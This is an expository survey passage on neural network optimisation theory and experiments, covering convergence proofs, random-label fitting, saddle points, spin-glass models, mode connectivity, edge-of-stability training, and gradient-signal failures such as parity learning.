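Tsipory and colleagues proved convergence for finite networks without requiring the weights to stay near their starting values. They study Langevin dynamics in continuous time, with a form of weight decay. The starting weights are Gaussian, with density p₀. The weight decay has exactly the strength that would preserve p₀ if there were no loss. With the loss included, the long-run density is

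p_∞(x) = p₀(x) e^(-βf(x))/Z,

where β is the inverse temperature and Z makes the total probability equal to one.

The proof uses this formula to show that unlikely events at the start remain unlikely throughout training. The argument is simplest if f never exceeds some number M. Let p_t be the density at time t. The largest value of p_t/p_∞ cannot increase over time, because the noise blurs any difference between the two distributions. This resembles the second law of thermodynamics. At the start, the ratio p₀/p_∞ = Ze^(βf) is at most Ze^(βM). Since p_∞/p₀ is at most 1/Z, multiplying the two bounds gives

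p_t(x) ≤ e^(βM) p₀(x) at every time t.

So no event can become more than e^(βM) times as likely as it was at the start. The squared loss of a network has no upper limit M, so Tsipory and colleagues prove a more general inequality, which they call a change-of-measure inequality. For any α > 1 and any non-negative function φ of the weights,

E_t[φ] ≤ (E₀[e^(2(α-1)βf)])^(1/(2α)) · (E₀[φ^(α/(α-1))])^((α-1)/α),

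where E_t is the average at time t and E₀ the average at the start. The right-hand side depends only on the starting distribution.

They apply this to the event that λ is too small. At the start, λ is at least a constant times m, except with probability about e^(-cm/(n log n)). In the simple version of the argument, they multiply this probability by e^(βM), and the product remains tiny if m is much larger than βn log n, so the width has to grow with β. Stronger noise makes β smaller, which gives better control of the kernel.

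### The loss floor

Noise also keeps the loss from reaching zero. In continuous time, the average loss changes at the rate

E[-‖∇f‖² + (1/β)(sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues) - (1/β)(effect of weight decay)].

The kernel bound makes the first term at most about -(2λ/n)f. The change-of-measure inequality limits the other terms, as well as the contribution from the rare cases in which λ is small. The result is that the average loss falls geometrically towards a floor:

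E[f_t] ≤ (E[f₀] - floor) · e^(-cmt/n) + floor.

With standard scaling and one hidden layer, the floor is of order

βe^(-cm/(βn log n)) + n/β.

With more layers, the last term is n²/β. To bring the floor below ε, β must be large enough to make that term small, and then m must be large enough to make the exponential small. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the requirements are:

| | One hidden layer | Several hidden layers |
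|---|---|---|
| Inverse temperature β | n/ε | n²/ε |
| Width m | n²/ε | n³/ε |
| Width for n = 50,000, ε = 0.1 | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | 1.25 × 10¹⁵ |

These widths are larger than those in the best proofs for lazy training, but the result improves on earlier work by allowing the weights to move far from their initial values and by keeping β out of the exponent of the convergence rate. In the bounds of Raginsky and colleagues, the time can grow exponentially with β because their proof requires the process to reach the Gibbs distribution. Tsipory and colleagues avoid this requirement by bounding the loss directly.

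They argue that no result this general can allow β to grow more slowly than n. The theorem covers random targets, which nobody can predict on new data. A separate bound limits the gap between the loss on new data and the training loss to order √(β/n). If β grew more slowly than n, this gap would vanish, and a low training loss would imply accurate predictions of random targets.

For a network with one hidden layer, switching off the noise after a suitable time lets the loss reach zero. The probability that this happens approaches one as n grows, provided the number of inputs grows more slowly than √n.

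The theorem also covers only squared loss, a single output, continuous time and a constant number of layers. The activation functions must be smooth, with bounded output in the last hidden layer, so tanh qualifies but ReLU does not. The inputs must be sufficiently distinct and have equal norms, and the noise must have the same strength in every direction. The method also fails for mean-field scaling, which would require both β to be at least of order nm and m to be at least of order βn.

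In experiments with one hidden layer, the loss levelled off at a value proportional to 1/β, as predicted, and the gradients of the outputs turned far from their initial directions. This change in direction suggests that training was not lazy, but it doesn't show that the network learned useful features, because even without a loss, noise and weight decay would eventually replace the starting weights with a fresh random draw and turn the gradients too. The proof shows only that training preserves good properties of the random initialization.

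### How both groups of results can be true

Yun and colleagues constructed spurious minima that exist at every width of two or more, including widths at which gradient descent provably succeeds. The two results are consistent because the convergence theorems concern the path from a random start. The construction needs every hidden unit to be active on every example. If the starting weights are independent and symmetric about zero, each unit is active on a given example with probability at most ½, so all m units are active on all the data with probability at most 2^(-m), or about 10⁻³⁰¹ for 1,000 units. Other regions of weight space may contain spurious minima too, but in a wide enough network gradient descent reaches zero loss before encountering them.

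Safran and Shamir train networks with at most 20 units on an objective that averages over infinitely many inputs, so a theorem that requires the width to grow with the number of examples does not apply. The hardness results for small networks also concern networks too small to fit arbitrary data.

The difference between ReLUs and smooth activations does not explain the disagreement. Several lazy-training proofs cover ReLU networks, and Yun and colleagues also constructed a dataset on which the loss of tanh and sigmoid networks has a spurious minimum.

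### Transformers and realistic widths

Large language models are transformers, which use attention layers to combine information from different tokens (small pieces of text). According to *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn* (2026), most theory about training transformers covers a single layer. For example, *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) proves a PL inequality for a one-layer transformer that learns to imitate a step of gradient descent on a classification problem. The loss cannot reach zero there, so f* in this inequality is above zero.

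For deeper models, theorists again use the tangent kernel. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections* (2025) proves geometric convergence to zero loss under conditions on the starting weights and step size. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues, 2026) considers the limit of infinitely many attention layers, each with infinitely many heads. It proves geometric convergence if the kernel is positive at the start and the starting loss is small enough. A small starting loss helps because the path length is at most √(2f₀/μ), so the path is too short for the kernel to degenerate. *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers* (2026) uses the same idea to prove that the smallest eigenvalue stays above half its starting value as long as the parameter distribution stays close to where it began.

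Barboni and colleagues also identified when the kernel is positive, which is almost always the case for finite sets of tokens drawn at random from a continuous distribution. But their model contains only attention layers, and a small starting loss means that training begins near a solution.

Language models fall outside these guarantees because they usually train on more tokens than they have parameters. The kernel then has more rows than there are parameters, so its smallest eigenvalue is zero. Text is also not fully predictable, so the lowest achievable loss is normally above zero and unknown.

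According to *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026), a general theory for finite non-linear networks "remains elusive" unless it assumes lazy training, a start near a good solution or special structure.

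## What do experiments on trained networks show?

If we know f*, the lowest possible loss, we can confirm that a point is a global minimum by comparing its loss with f*. Squared-error and cross-entropy losses cannot be negative, so a loss of 0.001 is within 0.001 of f*, whatever the network, data or algorithm. But this bound shows that a loss is nearly optimal only when the loss is close to zero.

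### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 training images with randomly chosen classes, then trained standard networks with the same SGD settings as for the true labels.

| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.78% |
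| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Training took longer than with true labels, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of Gaussian noise. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without retuning.

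Zhang and colleagues construct a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + k parameters that fits any labels on n examples with k inputs each. For CIFAR-10, that is 103,072 parameters. Weights that fit random labels therefore had to exist, but it was surprising that SGD found them. The hardness proofs for small networks rely on data that encodes a hard computational problem. Random labels contain no pattern that could help SGD, yet they hardly slowed it down in networks this large.

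A network can classify every image correctly and still have a high loss. An image counts as correct when its true class gets the highest probability, and with ten classes that probability can be barely above 0.1, which gives a cross-entropy of 2.3. A low enough average loss does guarantee high accuracy, because a misclassified image has a probability of at most ½ for its true class and so a loss of at least 0.69. With an average loss of 0.001, at most 72 of 50,000 images can be misclassified.

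With weight decay, the final loss no longer shows how close SGD came to the global minimum, because the penalty on the weights raises the minimum value of the objective, f*, to an unknown positive number. AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit the random labels. SGD may have stopped short of the global minimum, or the global minimum itself may fit the labels poorly because a better fit would require weights with too large a penalty.

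The certificate also covers only the training data. Networks trained on random labels had a test accuracy of about 10%, no better than guessing. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out, the same networks reach low test error when the labels are real, so a near-zero training loss does not determine how well a network predicts new data.

### Language models have an unknown floor

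A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, and text is not fully predictable. When two continuations are equally likely, the best possible average loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Nobody knows the best possible average loss for all text, or how close a given architecture can come to it. A final loss of 2.5 could therefore be almost optimal or far from it.

Comparing runs of the same model on the same data can still prove that one did not reach f*, because another run may end at a lower loss. In *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, Defazio (2025) trained a language model with 120 million parameters on 200 billion tokens, using both the popular optimiser AdamW and AdamC, a version with corrected weight decay. He tuned the learning rate separately for each, and AdamC ended at a notably lower loss, so the AdamW run did not reach f*. Equal losses would not have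 proved that either run reached f*, because both could have stopped at the same distance above it.

### Do high stationary points curve downward?

Before the random-label experiments, researchers had tried to explain successful training by studying the stationary points of network losses. Physicists had shown that, for certain random functions of many variables, a stationary point far above the global minimum is almost always a saddle with many downhill directions, because a large random matrix is extremely unlikely to have only positive eigenvalues.

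In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) tested whether neural networks behave the same way. They used small networks and shrank the images to 10 by 10 pixels so that they could compute the full Hessian. They used Newton's method to find stationary points of every kind. It divides the gradient component along each Hessian eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue. On x₁² - x₂², a Newton step from any point lands exactly on the saddle at the origin. They ran 200 searches on the MNIST handwritten digits, half from points near training paths and half from random weights.

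The points they found lay close to a curve on which the share of negative eigenvalues rises with the error. Many eigenvalues were also near zero, which indicates plateaus. In a separate experiment on a network with seven hidden layers, SGD stalled at an error of 1.0. Dauphin and colleagues then switched to a method that divides by the absolute value of each eigenvalue so that it moves away from saddles. The error fell to 0.57, so SGD had not stalled at a global minimum.

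Later work cast doubt on the curve. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, showed that such searches can stop where the gradient is not zero. This happens where the Hessian maps the gradient to zero, so that the slope does not change, to first order, along the direction of the gradient. Their example is

f(x, y) = ¼x⁴ - 3x² + 9x + 0.9y⁴ + 5y² + 40.

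The only stationary point of f is the global minimum at (-3, 0), where f = 6.25. But from some starting points, the search ends near (1.41, 0), where f is about 47.7 and the slope is 3.3.

Frye and colleagues ran 100 searches on a small network trained to reproduce 4-by-4-pixel digits. Only 14% found likely stationary points, while 28% ended in these "gradient-flat" regions and the rest met neither criterion. The points with the flattest gradients still formed a curve much like the one from 2014. The likely stationary points did not follow that curve. Their loss equalled that of a network with all weights set to zero, although few of their eigenvalues were negative. Dauphin and colleagues had not reported how small the gradient was at their points, so the 2014 curve may not describe stationary points. Frye and colleagues also found a bad local minimum on a larger network with randomly labelled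 images.

### The spin-glass comparison

Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, tried to derive the favourable picture from a model of the network itself. The output of a ReLU network is a sum over the active paths from an input to the output, where each path contributes its input multiplied by the weights along it. They assumed that the inputs on different paths are independent Gaussian numbers, that whether a path is active doesn't depend on the inputs, that a few distinct weights recur evenly throughout the network, and that the weights lie on a sphere. Under these assumptions, the loss becomes a random polynomial that physicists use to describe spin glasses, which are magnets with irregularly aligned spins.

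Consider a polynomial of degree three in a large number Λ of variables, with an average value of 0. Its global minimum is about -1.657Λ, and almost all its local minima have values between that and about -1.633Λ. A typical local minimum is therefore within 1.5% of the global minimum. But the barriers between minima grow in proportion to Λ, so finding the global minimum takes exponentially long. Choromanska and colleagues considered this harmless in practice because the global minimum often overfits the training data.

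"The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks" compared its spin-glass model with 1,000 trained networks, each with one hidden layer of 25 to 500 units, on shrunken MNIST images. The final test losses varied less as the networks got wider, as in the spin-glass simulations. This agrees with the model but doesn't measure the distance to the global minimum f*, since all the runs could have ended similarly far above it. The correlation between training loss and test loss fell from 0.76 at 25 units to 0.41 at 500, so a slightly lower training loss mattered less for performance on new data in wide networks.

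Choromanska and colleagues call their own assumptions "possibly unrealistic". Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, extended the calculation beyond ReLUs and reported both strengths and weaknesses of spin-glass models. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), later researchers gave up deriving an explicit link between networks and spin glasses and instead studied gradient descent on spin-glass-like functions. The random-label results also contradict the model's prediction that reaching a global minimum takes exponentially long in large networks, because SGD reached almost zero loss without taking that long.

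### Flat paths between separate solutions

The predicted barriers are also hard to find. For *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018), Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues trained ten copies of each of several image-recognition networks from different random starts. They then looked for paths between the resulting weights along which the loss stays low. The copies were distinct, and in the more advanced architectures any two shared at most 70% of their mistakes on test images.

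The loss is high on the straight line between two solutions. Draxler and colleagues placed a chain of points along this line and moved each point downhill. They moved the points only at right angles to the chain, which kept them from sliding to the ends, and added points wherever the loss between neighbours was too high. Each path took about as much computation as training the network once. On the final paths, the training loss stayed close to its value at the two ends. Garipov and colleagues independently reported the same finding the same year.

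The highest loss on a path is an upper limit on the barrier between its ends, so finding a flat path proves that there is no substantial barrier, but failing to find one does not prove that there is one. This makes it harder to interpret the results of *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes* (2021), whose searches found high barriers at some combinations of width and batch size.

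The ends of a flat path need not be global minima. For instance, the loss ½(max(0, w) - 1)² is flat for all negative w, where its value is ½, but its minimum is 0. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that the ends of the measured paths are trained solutions, not exact global minima. The flatness is also a property of the solutions that training finds, not of all good solutions. *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (2019) constructs a two-layer network with more parameters than it needs, in which some optima have no low-loss path between them.

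Part of the loss barrier on the straight line between two trained networks may come from the order of their hidden units. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) describes a hypothesis that the loss stays low along this line if one network's units are suitably reordered.

SGD rarely travels along the flat paths. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) attributes this to curvature. The low-loss region usually narrows away from the trained solutions, and noise tends to carry SGD back toward the wider parts. A run can therefore stay in one place even when no loss barrier surrounds it.

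### Training at the edge of stability

The descent lemma guarantees that a gradient step lowers f only if the step size η is below 2/L. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues tested this condition in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) by training networks with exact gradients and measuring the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. On a quadratic, gradient descent oscillates with growing amplitude once the sharpness exceeds 2/η.

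In one experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 images with a step size of η = 0.01. The sharpness rose until it reached 2/η = 200, and the weights began to swing back and forth. About 215 steps later, the loss jumped, but training did not diverge. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200, and the loss rose and fell over short periods while decreasing over longer ones. They found the same pattern in many architectures, including a transformer trained on text.

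Steps small enough to satisfy the lemma are impractical. When VGG, a standard network, was trained on CIFAR-10 with tiny steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the limit would have required η < 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, whereas training with η = 0.16 finished in 329 steps.

The two-weight loss ½(ab - 1)² shows how gradient descent can recover from such swings. Its minima form the curve ab = 1, where the sharpness is a² + b². With η = ½, only minima with sharpness below 4 are stable. Suppose gradient descent starts at (2, 0.51), next to a minimum with sharpness 4.25. It swings across the valley, and in 25 steps the error |ab - 1| grows from 0.02 to about 0.2 and the loss rises from 0.0002 to 0.02. But each step multiplies a² - b² by 1 - η²(ab - 1)², which brings a and b closer together and leads to a flatter part of the valley. Once the sharpness is below 4, the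 swings die out and the loss goes to zero.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) analysed another simple function in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*. They proved that, from a large region of starting points, gradient descent ends with sharpness close to 2/η, as it does in neural networks. No such proof covers the networks Cohen and colleagues trained. The sharpness rises less in very wide networks, which fits the lazy-training theorems, where the Hessian hardly changes. With SGD, the sharpness does not settle at a predictable value, although larger steps and smaller batches still lead to flatter regions.

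### Weights that never settle

The gradient may remain large even after the loss levels off. In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) measured the gradient of the full training loss while training ResNet-101, a large image-recognition network, on ImageNet. Whenever they held the learning rate constant, the loss stopped improving but the gradient norm did not approach zero. Lowering the learning rate made the norm larger. Extending one run from 90 to 300 passes through the data did not bring the norm close to zero, and the loss did not clearly improve after about 50 passes.

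At a constant learning rate of 0.1, the gradient norm stayed at roughly 0.4 to 0.5. If the descent lemma applied and the gradients were exact, each step would lower the loss by at least 0.1 × 0.4²/2 = 0.008, and 1,000 steps would lower it by at least 8. The loss cannot fall that far, because guessing among 1,000 classes gives a loss of only 6.9 and the loss cannot go below zero. Noise and curvature cancel the decrease expected from the slope.

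The kinks of ReLUs are not the cause, since Transformer-XL, a language model without such kinks, behaved the same way. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the weights keep moving while their long-run distribution stops changing. For example, gradient descent on 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂ converges with a step size of 0.01 but ends up cycling among a few points with a step size of 0.04. Their theorem explains how the average loss can stop changing, but does not bound how far that loss is above f*. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, where networks can fit all the data, the gradient norm did go to zero.

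### Gradient norms that rise late in training

In Defazio's AdamW run, the gradient norm more than doubled towards the end, which is the late rise that Gruntkowska and colleagues mention in their case against stationarity. Defazio traced it to normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network. If a normalisation layer directly follows a layer with weights x, multiplying x by a positive number does not change the network's output. The gradient with respect to x is then perpendicular to x, so an SGD step with learning rate η and gradient g adds η²‖g‖² to ‖x‖². Weight decay of strength α removes about 2αη‖x‖². The two balance when

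‖g‖/‖x‖ = √(2α/η).

Cutting the learning rate to a quarter therefore doubles the gradient-to-weight ratio that training moves towards. As the learning rate approaches zero at the end of a run, the gradient grows relative to the weights. To prevent this, AdamC reduces the weight decay in proportion to the learning rate. This largely removed the rise in the language model, but a slower upward trend remained in an image-recognition network trained with a similarly corrected SGD.

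Normalisation also makes the gradient norm a poor measure of success. Multiplying the weights x by 10 makes the gradient with respect to x ten times smaller, although the network still computes the same function. Enlarging these weights could therefore meet a target of ‖∇f‖ ≤ ε without any learning.

### When the gradient has almost no signal

Training can also fail because the gradient barely depends on the target function. In a parity problem, the inputs are k numbers, each 1 or -1, and the target is the product of the inputs in a hidden subset S. With 100 inputs, a network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs can compute any such product exactly, so f* = 0. Gaussian elimination can find S from slightly more than 100 random examples.

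Let g be the network's output, χ the target, and f half the expected squared error over all 2^k inputs. Then

∇f = E[g∇g] - E[χ∇g].

Only the second term depends on S. The 2^k possible targets are uncorrelated, so the squared norms of this term sum to E[‖∇g‖²] over all subsets. For a typical subset, the term's squared norm is therefore about 2^(-k) times E[‖∇g‖²]. With 100 inputs, the term is about 10¹⁵ times smaller than a typical ∇g, far below the precision of 32-bit arithmetic. Estimating it from random examples would take a batch of about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, examples.

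This differs from getting trapped in a spurious minimum, which a few extra units mostly prevented in Safran and Shamir's experiments. For parities, extra units do not improve the signal-to-noise ratio, and restarting doesn't help because the signal is weak at almost every starting point. The calculation averages over all subsets, so it does not rule out learning products of only two or three inputs. It also does not rule out a large network memorising a fixed set of examples. Such a network could reach zero training loss, as with random labels, and still do no better than chance on new inputs.

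*Limits of End-to-End Learning* (2017) reports a training failure that may have a similar cause. The experiment stacked extra modules on top of a network that recognises digits, and trained everything together. With one extra module, accuracy was nearly 99%. With two, only 3 of 10 runs learned to recognise all ten digits, and with four the networks did not learn at all. Training one layer at a time avoided the problem, so good weights existed. The paper attributes the failure to the later layers' effect on the gradient. With four modules, training also left the filters in the first layer intact, which fits a weak gradient better than convergence to a poor local minimum.

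### Plateaus in transformers

Transformers trained on algorithmic tasks often spend a long time at nearly constant loss before it suddenly drops. If training stopped during this plateau, the result would look like a spurious minimum. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) found that during the plateau, the model's outputs tend to repeat the same tokens and its internal representations of different tokens become nearly parallel. The plateau lasts because the model is slow to learn which earlier tokens its attention layers should use, though the paper leaves open why this is slow. Deep linear networks have similar plateaus near non-strict saddles, but a long plateau followed by a drop is not enough to tell whether the cause is such a saddle or a weak gradient signal.
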